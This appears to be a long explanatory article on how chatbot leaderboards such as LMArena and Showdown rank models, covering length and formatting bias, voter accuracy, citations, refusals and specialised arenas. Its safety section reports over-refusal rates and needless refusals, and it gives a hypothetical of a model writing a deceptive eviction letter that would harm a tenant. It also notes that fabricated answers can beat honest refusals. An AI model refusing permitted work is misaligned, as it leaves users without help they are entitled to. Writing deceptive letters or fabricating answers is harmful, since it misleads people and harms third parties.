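An advantage of 43 points means the longer of two otherwise equal answers wins about 56 times in 100. It is also larger than the 26-point gap between first and tenth place in the text ranking of late November 2026. Each formatting feature adds less than one extra win in 100. Formatting looks more important when the fit leaves out length, because longer answers tend to contain more lists and headings, and the fit then attributes the effect of length to them.

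LMArena reviewed votes from April to July 2025 and found that the style effects were fairly stable over time. Its public dataset includes the token and formatting counts, so outsiders can repeat the adjustment on those votes.

Style control changed some ranks a great deal when LMSYS introduced it. Models could share a rank at the time, and five shared sixth place before the adjustment.

| Model | Plain rank | Length only | Formatting only | Both | Hard prompts, plain → both |
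|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 → 1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 5 → 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 16 | 14 | 8 | 11 | 11 → 7 |

Grok-2 mini, a small model from Elon Musk's xAI, fell furthest. Claude 3 Opus gained much more from the formatting correction than from the length correction, so its plain layout had probably lost it more votes than its brevity had. LMSYS also reported a substantial rise for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Llama stayed sixth overall, but three of the models that had been tied with it dropped below it.

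GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to eleventh on hard prompts after the adjustment, even though one might expect people with difficult questions to care less about presentation.

These changes matched the suspicion that prompted the work. This is mildly reassuring but not independent evidence, because LMSYS chose the features knowing which models seemed to rank too high. A correction can also move models in the expected direction and still be too strong or too weak.

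### From an option to the default

Style control began as an optional view. By late August 2025 it was evidently the default for ordinary chat, because Arena announced on August 26 that its web search ranking would return to the plain Bradley–Terry fit by default. Arena made the change because style had different effects on search answers, and it wanted to study them first.

The scores in Arena's main text table are therefore adjusted for length and formatting. The win rates calculated from them apply to battles between answers that are similar in both, so a model that usually writes more than its rivals probably wins somewhat more often in practice.

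In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emoji and tone. A Google language model labelled the tone of each chatbot's replies on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Emoji had almost no effect, with a coefficient of −0.004 compared with 0.238 for length. Very positive tone had a coefficient of 0.029, neutral tone −0.026 and negative tone −0.043. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose after the full adjustment, while Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell.

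Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time, but these raw win rates also reflect every other difference between the answers, such as length and which model wrote them. The small coefficients suggest that these differences explain much of the apparent advantage of a cheerful tone.

LMArena's sample answers show how tone can get mixed up with quality. In the negative example, a user asks how many sisters Sally has if she has three brothers and each brother has two sisters. The chatbot complains that the user didn't need to mention that Sally is a girl, then answers seven. The correct answer is one, so the reply should lose whatever its tone. In the very negative example, the chatbot bluntly but correctly tells a user that Egypt has never been transported across the Golden Gate Bridge.

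Very negative answers beat neutral answers 54% of the time and negative answers 65% of the time. LMArena attributes this to some people asking the chatbot to insult them for fun. For those requests, a harsh tone is part of the task, so correcting for tone would remove some of the credit for doing it well.

LMArena said it would soon offer the tone adjustment in every category. It has since used the same technique to adjust for factors unrelated to writing, such as the advantage of the left-hand answer in battles inserted into ordinary chats.

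### Style on Showdown

Showdown has used style control since its launch in September 2025, but it measures style differently:

| | Arena's four-feature version | Showdown |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Difference relative to the total length | Difference in tokens |
| Formatting | Headings, lists and bold text separately | One count of all Markdown elements |
| Speed | Not included | Difference in loading time |

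Arena's length control uses the relative difference in length, so it treats a 2,000-token answer against a 1,000-token one like a 40-token answer against a 20-token one. Showdown uses the absolute difference, so a gap of 1,000 tokens counts the same whether the shorter answer has 50 tokens or 5,000. Either method could be wrong for very long answers, where another thousand tokens may start to annoy people.

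On Showdown, an answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. If the remaining 13% or so were ties, the longer answer won about 77% of decisive votes, or a lead of roughly 210 points. This is far more than Arena's 43 points, but the two can't be compared directly because 2,000 tokens is a gap of around 1,500 words, and the Showdown figures aren't adjusted for which models wrote the longer answers.

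The rank changes are easier to compare. This table shows what each of Showdown's corrections did on its own and together:

| Model | Plain rank | Loading time | Length | Formatting | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
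| Claude Opus 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4 (Thinking) | 6 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Answer length strongly affects scores on both platforms. Arena's adjustment did not change first place in 2024, but Showdown's did. Gemini 2.5 Pro led Showdown's unadjusted ranking but was 53 points behind GPT-5 Chat in the published one. According to the appendix to Scale AI's report, the Gemini models wrote the longest answers and lost the most points to the length correction.

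The appendix also shows effects that don't show up in the ranks. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini both gained points from the formatting correction, although o4-mini stayed in twelfth place. Llama 4 Maverick's score can't change because Scale AI fixes it at 1,000 as the reference point, so any effect of a correction on Llama appears in the other models' scores instead.

Loading time is the most questionable of the three corrections. A "thinking" model works through a problem before replying, which makes it slower but may also improve the answer. Scale AI found that it did help on difficult prompts. If the correction removes the whole advantage associated with waiting, it may remove some of that improvement too. The thinking and ordinary versions of Claude Opus 4 shared sixth place before the corrections, and the ordinary version was five places ahead afterwards. The length correction contributed more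 to that gap than the loading-time correction.

### When style and substance overlap

Style control works less well when style and quality vary together, as they often do. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where an answer that explains its steps is both longer and better. Style control could take away 43 points of a 70-point lead that a model earned entirely by including such explanations.

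Short answers can cause the same problem. A chatbot that refuses to write the boiler letter might reply with one sentence and lose to a full draft. The tenant rejected the reply because it contained no letter, but the statistical fit can attribute part of the loss to length. LMSYS mentioned words associated with refusals as a possible extra feature, but they weren't among the first four.

The correction can also be too weak, because it doesn't adjust for features left out of the fit. Bakshi and colleagues, for instance, also counted code blocks, table rows and paragraphs when they measured how alike two answers looked. If voters like tables, a model that uses many of them keeps most of the benefit. Flattery and a confident manner are harder to count, and a model can use plenty of both without writing more. Adding features isn't a complete solution, since each new one may remove credit for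 something readers had good reason to value.

The overall ranking also uses a single multiplier for length, which is a problem because it averages across every kind of prompt, from a request for a slogan to a request for a business plan. Arena's decision on web search shows that it doesn't expect style to have the same effect everywhere.

All these estimates come from votes on answers that happened to differ, so an experiment would provide better evidence. Researchers could remove the heading and bold formatting from an answer without changing its words, then randomly assign voters to see one of the two versions. Length is harder to test this way because extra words add either information or padding. LMSYS said in 2024 that it planned randomised trials of length and formatting, but the tone analysis the following April was still observational.

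Showdown accidentally came close to testing how formatting affects votes. The versions of o3 and o4-mini that developers access directly didn't reliably format their answers, and Scale AI showed voters the unedited output. Both models ranked low, and o3 rose from ninth to fifth when Scale AI corrected for formatting alone. This fits the idea that plain text loses votes, but nobody showed voters the same answers with formatting added.

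In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had a language model produce answers with chosen flaws, then asked crowd workers, experts and other language models to compare them. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. This is stronger evidence of rating error than a correlation between length and votes, because the researchers knew what was wrong with each answer. However, the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of length, because a very short answer may leave out something the reader needed.

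Language models used as judges have a similar weakness. *Style Outweighs Substance* compared their preferences with more concrete measures of how well models behave and found no correlation. Replacing human voters with AI judges is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

### Should style count?

LMSYS acknowledged that what counts as a distortion is partly a matter of interpretation. Someone choosing a chatbot to read every day will have to live with its style, so the unadjusted ranking is arguably the right one for them. A recipe in one unbroken paragraph is harder to cook from even if every step is correct, and treating layout as a distortion would ignore that fault.

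The adjusted ranking suits a company that will build a model into its own product and set the length and layout of the answers itself. A similar argument applies to ordinary users, who can ask for shorter answers. If style is easy to change and ability isn't, it makes sense to rank models on ability.

But it may be hard to change style alone. *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (2026) found that asking a chatbot for one style also changes other traits. For example, a chatbot asked to be concise also becomes less expert. A user who picks a wordy model and tells it to be brief may therefore not get the same quality in fewer words. To find out, they would have to compare models that have all been given that instruction, which neither version of the ranking does.

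Arena publishes both versions for text, web search, documents and questions about images, but only one for web development, where the page's appearance is part of the request.

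## Whether voters reward correct and safe answers

A tenant can usually tell whether a letter to the landlord sounds right, but may not know whether it states the law correctly. In 2024, Chiang and colleagues had graduate students fact-check a sample of Arena's battles, which gives one measure of how much voters miss. In each battle, GPT-4-Turbo, a strong model at the time, faced either Meta's small Llama-2-13B or OpenAI's older GPT-3.5-Turbo. The students could use a search engine and didn't know which model wrote each answer.

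| | Against Llama-2-13B | Against GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors agreed with the first student | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Visitors agreed with the second student | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| The students agreed with each other | 89.8% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's wins according to visitors | 81.2% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's wins according to the first student | 89.4% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's wins according to the second student | 86.9% | 89.4% |

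Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement between students to prompts with no right answer. Visitors disagreed with the students somewhat more often, mostly because the visitors made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

The agreement rates are less impressive than they look, because GPT-4-Turbo won most of the battles. Two people who picked it 81% and 89% of the time, regardless of the battle, would agree about 75% of the time, which is close to the 73% agreement between visitors and the first student in the Llama battles. The same rough calculation, which ignores ties, gives 71% for visitors and the second student in the GPT-3.5 battles, where they actually agreed on 83%. The check is therefore better evidence that visitors recognise a much stronger model than that they notice when the weaker one gives the better answer.

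Visitors also understated GPT-4-Turbo's lead. The 81% win rate they gave it against Llama corresponds to about 250 points on Arena's scale, while the students' figures correspond to 330 and 370. Random mistakes could explain the difference. If GPT-4-Turbo deserved to win 88% of the time and visitors picked the wrong answer 9% of the time, it would win 81%. Such mistakes pull every win rate towards 50%, which shrinks the gaps between models without changing their order. Mistakes that favour a particular kind of answer are worse because they can change the order.

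### Votes on answers with a known solution

Correctness is easier to test in mathematics, because many problems have one right answer. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) took the mathematics prompts from Arena's 2025 dataset and kept 2,773 with a definite solution. Two language models marked the answers, and the researchers used the 2,143 battles where the two models agreed.

In 23% of these battles only one answer was right, and visitors chose it as the winner 74% of the time. Their mistakes tended to involve complex formulas and calculations that needed precision, such as discounts, taxes and square roots. In another 67% of battles both answers were right, and visitors still named a winner in 56% of those. These votes can be reasonable, since one solution may be easier to follow. Votes are harder to defend on the more than 1,000 prompts that contained only a greeting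 such as "hi there", where visitors picked a winner 79% of the time although the replies were often nearly the same.

If visitors choose a right answer over a wrong one only 74% of the time, the more accurate model can lose about half its lead. Suppose model A solves 90% of problems and model B solves 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. A alone is right in 18% of battles and B alone in 8%. If visitors always chose the right answer in those battles and split evenly in the rest, A would win 55% of all battles and lead by 35 points. If they chose the right answer 74% of the time instead, A would win 52.4% and lead by 17 points. A makes half as many mistakes as B, yet its 17-point lead would be smaller than the gap between first and tenth place in the November 2026 text ranking.

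*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* covers a wider range of subjects. It used a language model to grade the accuracy of both answers from 0 to 10 in 128,317 English battles from 2024 and 2025, then estimated how much accuracy and other features affected the votes. The table gives the results for a voter with average tastes when the two answers are otherwise equal.

| Difference between the answers | Wins in 100 for the first answer |
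|---|---|
| Accuracy of 7 against 3 | 73 |
| Accuracy of 10 against 7 | 57 |
| One standard deviation longer | 60 |
| With a table against without one | 54 |

Accuracy affected votes more than anything else in the study, but mostly at the low end of the scale. Voters usually reject a badly wrong answer, but their preference for a completely right answer over a mostly right one is much weaker, and extra length can sway them slightly more than that difference does. About 65% of the answers scored at least 8 for accuracy, so many battles fell in the range where accuracy mattered least.

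The researchers also estimate that 16% of users gave no weight to accuracy. This assumes that nobody prefers a less accurate answer. When they dropped the assumption, the votes were equally consistent with 10% of users mildly preferring less accurate answers. Errors by the AI judge could also make voters look indifferent to accuracy when they had only disagreed with an incorrect grade. A second AI judge placed an estimated 81% of answers in the same broad band (low, middle or high) as the first, so the grades are useful but far from definitive.

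### Citations and confident wording

People often rely on a citation instead of checking the claim. In March 2025 Arena opened a section for models that search the web and cite what they find. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 12,650 votes from the section's first seven weeks and found that answers with more citations tended to win.

They then used a language model to split the answers from 800 conversations into claims and judge whether the page cited for each claim supported it, contradicted it or was irrelevant. They added the counts of these three kinds of citation to a Bradley–Terry fit, as style control does with length and formatting. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29, and irrelevant ones had nearly the same coefficient, 0.27. Contradicting citations had no clear effect.

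A letter about the broken boiler could apparently gain almost as much favor with voters from a link to a page that never mentions heating as from a link to the relevant law. The most likely explanation is that few voters open the links. But these are correlations from a small sample, and an answer with many irrelevant citations might also be better in ways the researchers didn't measure.

The same study has some evidence that voters do notice better information. Miroyan and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search in ordinary chat. They hid the citations, so voters couldn't favor an answer for having more links. Overall, the two versions did about equally well, with 26% of votes for the version with search, 28% for the one without and 45% ties. But when the request was to look up a fact, voters clearly preferred the version with search.

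*Style Over Substance* found that raters could prefer answers with factual errors to answers that were too short. Raters may also trust confident wording instead of checking the facts. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) later tested this by instructing models to write more or less assertively, then having crowd workers and experts mark the errors in each answer. The crowd workers found fewer factual errors and inconsistencies than the experts, and missed more of them when the answer was assertive.

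This is good evidence that people miss more mistakes when an answer sounds confident, because the researchers changed the tone on purpose. However, telling a model to be less assertive also made it refuse in 24% of cases instead of 3.5%, and the researchers left the refusals out of these results, so the remaining cautious answers may have been to easier questions. Unlike Arena's visitors, the crowd workers had been asked to look for errors, so visitors may well miss more.

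In real Arena votes, confident wording seems to matter less on average. *The Value of Personalization* estimates that a tentative tone leads to only two or three fewer wins in 100 when accuracy and other features are equal. But that average includes many accurate answers, where confident wording has no mistakes to hide, so the effect could be larger among wrong answers.

### Persuasion or preference

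Landgrebe and Smith (2026) conclude in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive typical users find answers to typical questions, not how well models handle long tasks with real consequences. This is part of their broader argument that human-level machine intelligence is impossible.

The evidence they give for this conclusion doesn't support it well. Companies privately tested many versions of a model on Arena, and a sampling policy gave some models more battles than others. Both could distort a ranking even if every voter checked every fact. The citation result would have supported their conclusion better. The mathematics votes count against the strongest version of their claim, since a correct answer beat an incorrect one about three times in four. Correct answers may also be more persuasive, but if so, persuasiveness isn't such a bad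 thing to measure.

In Arena's defence, Miroyan and colleagues, who include several of its developers, argue that a vote is meant to show which answer suited the user better, not which is true. They point out that only the person who wrote a prompt knows what they wanted from it. Three experts who judged 100 of the search battles agreed with the users 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with 50% for guessing. Miroyan and colleagues expected some disagreement because many prompts have no single correct answer.

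This reply is fair for the tone of a letter but works less well for citations, because someone who asks for sources presumably wants them to support the claims. If voters opened the links and found half of them irrelevant, many would probably change their vote. Arena records preferences formed with limited information, which can differ from what the same people would prefer after checking. Miroyan and colleagues accept that votes may depart from objective standards, and suggest measuring factual accuracy as well.

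### Whether votes still separate the strongest models

In early September 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was two points behind the leader of Arena's text ranking, although Anthropic had released several newer models. In IT之家's table for that week, the newer Claude Opus 5 was twelve points below Opus 4.6. In mid-November, Opus 4.6 had the same score as the newly released Claude Fable 5.2.

Rankings based on tests look very different. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, combines nine tests into an index that gives equal weight to office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks that model first of 74, with 65 points against a median of 40 for comparable models. The table compares some of the firm's scores with Arena's for 16–22 November, as IT之家 reported them. The models' effort settings differ slightly between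 columns.

| Model | Test-based index | Arena, text | Arena, web development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | 1503 ±9 | 1824 ±16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 1506 ±6 | 1819 ±11 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 1520 ±5 | not in the top ten |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | 1482 ±8 | 1683 ±9 |

The index and Arena use different point scales, so only the order of the models is comparable. Arena's text votes put the top three models in the reverse order. Gemini 4 Argon is 15 points behind Fable 5.2 on the tests, but Arena's visitors would be expected to prefer its answers to Fable 5.2's about 52% of the time.

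One explanation is that most chat prompts are too easy to show the difference. The index includes scientific research tasks and changes to real software projects, and Fable 5.2 averaged 44 minutes and about $27 per task. Few people ask for anything like that in a chat window. By 2025, both models were right in two thirds of the mathematics battles that Jung and colleagues examined, and models have improved a great deal since. When both answers are right, even an expert voter can't use correctness to pick the more capable model.

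Voters may also be unable to check the harder answers. Arena's coding ranking, which apparently covers coding requests in ordinary chats, had only 19 points between first and tenth place in early September. In web development, where voters can look at the finished page and try the buttons, the gap was 172 points. A 19-point lead means winning about 53 battles in 100, and a 172-point lead means winning about 73. Building a website is also harder than many chat requests, so the wider gap may not be due to checking alone. Missed errors can shrink a lead but can't reverse it unless they favour one side. If Argon's lead over Fable 5.2 is real, voters must like something else about its answers.

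The last possibility is that the models really are about equal in everyday use. Opus 4.6 may already have been writing a letter about a boiler, for example, as well as anyone needs. But visitors rejected both answers in 15% of English battles in 2024 and 2025, so there was still some room for improvement. Voters also seem to have remained able to tell models apart. Chen and colleagues found that the stronger model's share of decisive votes held steady in 2024, though the models they studied differed more than today's leaders.

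It is hard to tell whether models get similar text scores because the prompts are easy or because the models are equally good, since good models do equally well on easy prompts. Together, these two explanations probably account for most of the closeness in the text ranking, because the gaps are much larger when people ask for websites. The weak connection between votes and tests also appeared in the 2024 and 2025 votes, where a ten-point lead on an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis index was associated with a win rate of only 53%, after the researchers accounted for accuracy and style. Near-equal text scores are therefore poor evidence that newer models have stopped improving.

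### Why safety is hard to see in a vote

Suppose a landlord asks for a letter that falsely tells a tenant they must leave within 24 hours. One model writes a convincing letter, and the other refuses and explains the law. The landlord will probably vote for the letter, and the tenant it would harm has no part in the vote.

Refusals are unpopular even when nobody has asked for anything harmful. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found that people were most satisfied with genuine answers, less satisfied with made-up ones and least satisfied with refusals. When refusals were infrequent, adding an explanation raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91, but people who received explained refusals were still slightly less satisfied overall than those who received no refusals. A chatbot that admits it doesn't know would probably lose a battle against one that makes up an answer,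 unless the voter notices that the answer is made up.

Models differ widely in how often they refuse. *RAW* (2026), a study of real chat logs, gives refusal rates for the riskiest tenth of prompts. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 refused 11% of them. GPT-4 Turbo refused 42% in its November 2023 version and 26% in its January 2024 version. Claude Instant 1 refused 85%. Refusals also discouraged users less from continuing the chat with each successive GPT-4 release, so how a model refuses may matter as well as how often.

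By a rough calculation, refusing unsafe requests could put a model about 10 points behind a rival that complies, which is more than the 7 points between first and second place in late November 2026. Moderation software flagged as unsafe about 3% of the requests that Chiang and colleagues collected. A model that refused all of those, lost each of those battles, and matched the rival on everything else would win 48.5% of battles. The gap would be smaller against rivals that refuse the same requests.

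Voters are often right to punish a refusal, such as when a model won't explain how to kill a frozen computer program because the request contains the word "kill". But a vote doesn't show whether the refusal was justified, so a higher score could mean that a company removed either needless refusals or necessary ones.

Rare harms hardly affect a score even when voters notice them. If a model gave dangerous medical advice in one of every 10,000 battles and lost each of those battles, its score would fall by about 0.03 points, a change that is lost when Arena rounds scores to whole numbers. A hospital choosing a chatbot might consider that rate of dangerous advice unacceptable.

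Votes don't clearly reward political balance. Jung and colleagues found 81 decisive votes on disputed political or historical questions where one answer took a side and the other presented several views. The answer that took a side won 54% of them (95% interval 44% to 65%), so the sample is too small to show a preference either way. If voters favour answers that match their own politics, the result would depend on who voted.

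Chiang and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that they had measured helpfulness and overlooked safety, and said safety might need a parallel system. Arena now also publishes an Alignment Index.

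## Rankings for particular tasks and users

Arena's overall text score averages over everything its visitors ask, so it can mislead someone who wants only one kind of help. In a 2024 test by Chiang and colleagues, judged by an AI, GPT-4's win rate against Llama 2 70B was 97% on Python games but only 53% on film recommendations. These rates correspond to leads of about 585 and 23 points, though both are rough estimates from small samples, and the two models may be equally good at recommending films. GPT-4's overall lead would therefore have been of little use to someone who only wanted film recommendations.

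Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, argue that a single quality score systematically misrepresents users who favour fundamentally different behaviour. They use ideas from social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions, to look for leaderboards that stay stable across a mixed population. Arena and its rivals have mostly taken the simpler approach of publishing more rankings.

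### What a category costs in votes

Arena can rank models on one subject by running its usual calculation on only the votes about that subject. The scores are less certain because they use fewer votes, and a category with a quarter of the votes has margins of error about twice as wide.

The table estimates this for Gemini 4 Argon, which had 28,856 votes and a margin of ±5 in late November 2026. The estimates assume that Argon's votes divide the same way prompts did in 2025, and that Polish speakers ask about mathematics as often as everyone else.

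| Ranking | Share of votes | Argon's votes | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| All text | 100% | 28,856 | ±5 |
| Coding | 26% | 7,500 | ±10 |
| Creative writing | 12% | 3,500 | ±14 |
| Polish | 10% | 2,900 | ±16 |
| Mathematics | 7% | 2,000 | ±19 |
| Expert prompts | 5.5% | 1,600 | ±21 |
| Mathematics in Polish | 0.7% | 200 | ±60 |

Only 26 points separated first place from tenth in the text ranking that week, so a margin of ±21 would hide most of the differences among the top ten. The last row has far fewer than the 1,000 votes that Arena requires before it lists a model.

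A category ranking is still useful if the gaps between models grow more than the margins of error do. Arena recommends its expert category for telling leading models apart, presumably because hard questions expose more differences. The gap between first and tenth place was about three times as large in web development as in text.

Even web development can be too broad a category. In May 2026 Arena analysed more than 250,000 web development prompts and concluded that the combined ranking hid important differences. It added seven new categories that month (*Product Changelog*, 2026). In July it added a ranking that takes factual accuracy into account as well as preference, which may suit users who care more about accuracy than about a particular subject.

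### Predicting a ranking for one prompt

Prompt-to-Leaderboard, a method that Frick and colleagues published in 2025, ranks chatbots for individual prompts instead of categories of prompts. They trained a language model to read a prompt and predict a score for each chatbot. The differences between these scores give win rates in the usual way.

The language model learns from all the recorded votes together, so votes on one prompt can inform its predictions about similar ones. For example, it can make predictions for a letter about a broken boiler that nobody has voted on, if enough people have voted on other letters of complaint. A user can also get a personal ranking by averaging the predictions over the prompts they usually send.

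The predictions may be poor for unusual requests, and there will be few votes on those requests to check them against. The method also ignores who is asking, so two tenants who type the same words get the same ranking, even if one likes short letters and the other long ones.

Frick and colleagues used the predictions to build a router, which sends each prompt to the model predicted to do best. In January 2025 the router took first place on Arena. This is good evidence that models' relative strengths vary by prompt, because without useful information from the prompt, the router could at best have matched its strongest model.

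Arena now offers its own router, Max, which draws on more than 5 million votes and became the default for single-model chats in May 2026. According to Arena, the October version for longer tasks performs about as well as the top models and costs 37% less. With a router, people don't have to read a leaderboard, but its choices may still reflect the voters' tastes. If voters reward padded letters, for example, the router will tend to choose models that write them.

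### Showdown and the people behind the votes

Arena has little information about its voters, so it can't easily rank models by what lawyers or older people prefer. Showdown can try to, because its voters are registered users of Scale AI's chat tool. They vote during ordinary conversations, according to the *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*.

Voters on Scale AI's leaderboard come from more than 100 countries, according to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025). Scale AI doesn't pay them to vote, but it gives them free access to leading models that would typically cost hundreds of dollars a month. Voting is optional. The voters include physicians, lawyers and physicists, according to OODA Loop's article of the same title.

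Scale AI launched the Showdown ranking with breakdowns by country, education, age and language, and promised one by profession. It argued that other public leaderboards rely too heavily on hobbyists. Showdown's voters may well be more varied, but they are still people who joined a particular company's platform and wanted free access to AI. The number of countries doesn't show how many votes came from each.

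An early Showdown result shows how much a model's rank can depend on the setting. OpenAI offered GPT-5 in one version for chat and another for developers. The chat version came first in the published ranking, while the developer version did surprisingly badly. Scale AI acknowledged that OpenAI had optimised the developer version for coding and other work by software agents, and concluded that high scores on tests of ability don't translate directly into success in everyday chat. A developer who dismissed GPT-5 because of its Showdown rank might therefore have missed a good coding model.

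The differences between professions that Gu and colleagues found on Showdown could arise because programmers judge answers differently from letter writers, or because they ask for different things. Suppose everyone has the same tastes and asks only for code or letters, and model A beats model B 60% of the time on code and 45% of the time on letters. If 80% of programmers' requests are for code, A wins 57% of their battles. If only 20% of letter writers' requests are for code, A wins 48% of theirs. The two groups would get opposite rankings, but B would still be the better choice for a programmer who needed a letter.

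Small groups also make chance differences likely. If a model's score has a margin of ±20 among physicians and ±20 among lawyers, the two scores need to differ by about 28 points before the difference is clear. Ten groups and twenty models give 900 such comparisons, and in about 45 of them the scores would differ by enough to seem clear by chance alone.

### Samples chosen to represent a population

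Prolific, a company that recruits people for research studies, built a leaderboard called HUMAINE to address this problem. The company recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain from 22 demographic groups, rather than letting anyone take part. They talked with 28 models and compared them overall and on several specific qualities.

Prolific then weighted the results to match census figures. If people under 35 supplied 60% of the judgements but made up 30% of adults, for example, each of their judgements would count half as much. Arena can't do this without knowing its voters' ages. Weighting also can't correct for traits that the census doesn't record, such as an interest in AI.

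Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall in Prolific's 2025 results. People's preferences differed more by age than by any other trait Prolific examined, and some models' ranks shifted substantially between age groups. An average dominated by young people's ratings could therefore be a poor guide for a service used mostly by pensioners. People also found some qualities much harder to judge than others, calling 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety a tie, but only 10% of those on the overall winner.

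PRISM, a dataset released by Kirk and colleagues in 2024, covers more countries but has far fewer participants. About 1,500 people from 75 countries described their backgrounds and what they wanted from AI, then held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and graded the answers. Researchers can therefore connect a person's grades with their background and their questions. But an average of about 20 people per country is far too few for national rankings.

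### Arenas built for one kind of work

Some researchers have built separate platforms for people who do a particular kind of work. These platforms collect far fewer votes than Arena, but their judges have a practical use for the answers.

| Platform | Who judges | What they compare | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Arena | Programmers at work | Two suggestions for the code they are typing | More than 11,000 votes in the 2025 study |
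| SciArena | Researchers | Two long answers that cite scientific papers | More than 13,000 votes at launch in 2025 |
| Arena's Code Arena | Visitors to the site | Two working websites or apps | More than 250,000 prompts analysed by May 2026 |
| DSArena | People with data to analyse | Two complete reports, with code and files | 2,038 votes by November 2026 |

Copilot Arena runs inside a code editor and shows programmers two suggestions. Accepting one counts as a vote, so voting takes almost no extra effort. Their choice reflects the program they are actually writing, although they may delete the accepted code soon afterwards.

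OpenAI's o3 ranked first on SciArena when the platform launched, while Gemini 2.5 Pro led Arena's public votes around the same time. The platforms had different voters, questions and types of answers, so the difference in rankings can't be attributed to scientific expertise alone.

Visitors to Code Arena watch models build apps and judge whether each app works, how easy it is to use and how faithfully it follows the request, according to Briefly's *Code Arena Launches as a New Benchmark for Real-World AI Coding Performance*. At launch, Arena kept the older web development votes separate because the conditions had changed. The web development ranking differs clearly from the text ranking, in which the web development leader, Claude Fable 5.2, came seventh.

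DSArena has the fewest votes but records the most about each one. A user uploads a dataset and a request, such as a forecast of house prices, and picks one model (Sun, Huang and colleagues, *DSArena*, 2026). The platform picks a second model, hides both names and puts the results in random order. The user gets two complete analyses, each of which took an average of 12 minutes to produce. The PDF reports average 13 pages.

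Over four months, 779 people judged 12 models on DSArena. Claude Opus 5 came first with 1858 points, 133 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. The 95% interval for that lead is 73 to 196 points, so first place is secure despite the small number of votes. In Arena's text ranking, however, Claude Opus 5 trailed the older Claude Opus 4.6. People evidently find it easier to tell models apart when they see a whole piece of work, though DSArena's 12 models may also differ more in ability than Arena's leaders do.

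Users could explain why they chose the winner, and did so in 1,751 comparisons. They cited completeness in 61% of these, accuracy in 49%, better charts in 32% and speed in 11%. When Sun and colleagues ranked the models separately for each reason, Claude Opus 5 led on completeness and charts, while GPT-5.6 Sol led on accuracy. The accuracy ranking is based on users' unchecked impressions, so it gives someone who cares most about correct figures only a tentative reason to prefer GPT-5.6 Sol.

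The researchers also estimated which measurable features went with winning, after allowing for the models' general strength and for the other features:

| One standard deviation more of | Multiplies the odds of winning by | Equivalent lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Figures | 1.68 | 90 |
| Running time | 1.59 | 81 |
| Tables | 1.58 | 79 |
| Generated files | 1.24 | 37 |

Extra words had no clear effect of their own. Charts may win votes because they make results easier to understand, or because they make a weak analysis look thorough. The result for running time is also uncertain, because the voting data seem to cover only completed pairs and so probably leave out people who lost patience with a slow model. When users stopped a slow run after the other model had finished, they did so within ten minutes in 81% of cases.

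Sun and colleagues then had three language models judge 500 of the same pairs. Each model's choice matched the user's about two thirds of the time. In 37 pairs, all three models rated one report more correct and the other's figures better. Users chose the report rated more correct in 41% of these pairs, while the models chose it in 68% to 78%.

The judges had themselves decided which report was more correct, so it's hardly surprising that they usually preferred it. This makes the result weaker evidence than it looks that people reward appearance over accuracy. With 37 pairs, the users' figure is also uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way. The judges may be biased, since two of them came from companies with models in the competition, and Arena found that language models prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do.

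### From votes to records of work

Users need a long time to compare two 13-page reports, and even longer to compare two finished software projects. In June 2026 Arena introduced Agent Arena, which ranks AI agents on such work without using votes. AI agents are language models that can use tools such as web search, files and a command line to carry out a task in many steps.

Arena (2026) calls its method causal tracing. The platform randomly picks a model for each session, the user works with that model alone, and software searches the record for signs of success or failure. The first version used five signals:

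| Signal | What Arena counted |
|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click on "approve" or "disapprove" for a task |
| Praise or complaint | Whether messages such as "looks great" outnumbered ones such as "this is broken" |
| Steerability | Whether the user accepted the agent's fix after correcting it |
| Command recovery | How many more commands the agent needed after one of its commands failed, with a penalty for giving up |
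| Invented tools | Whether the agent tried to use a tool that doesn't exist |

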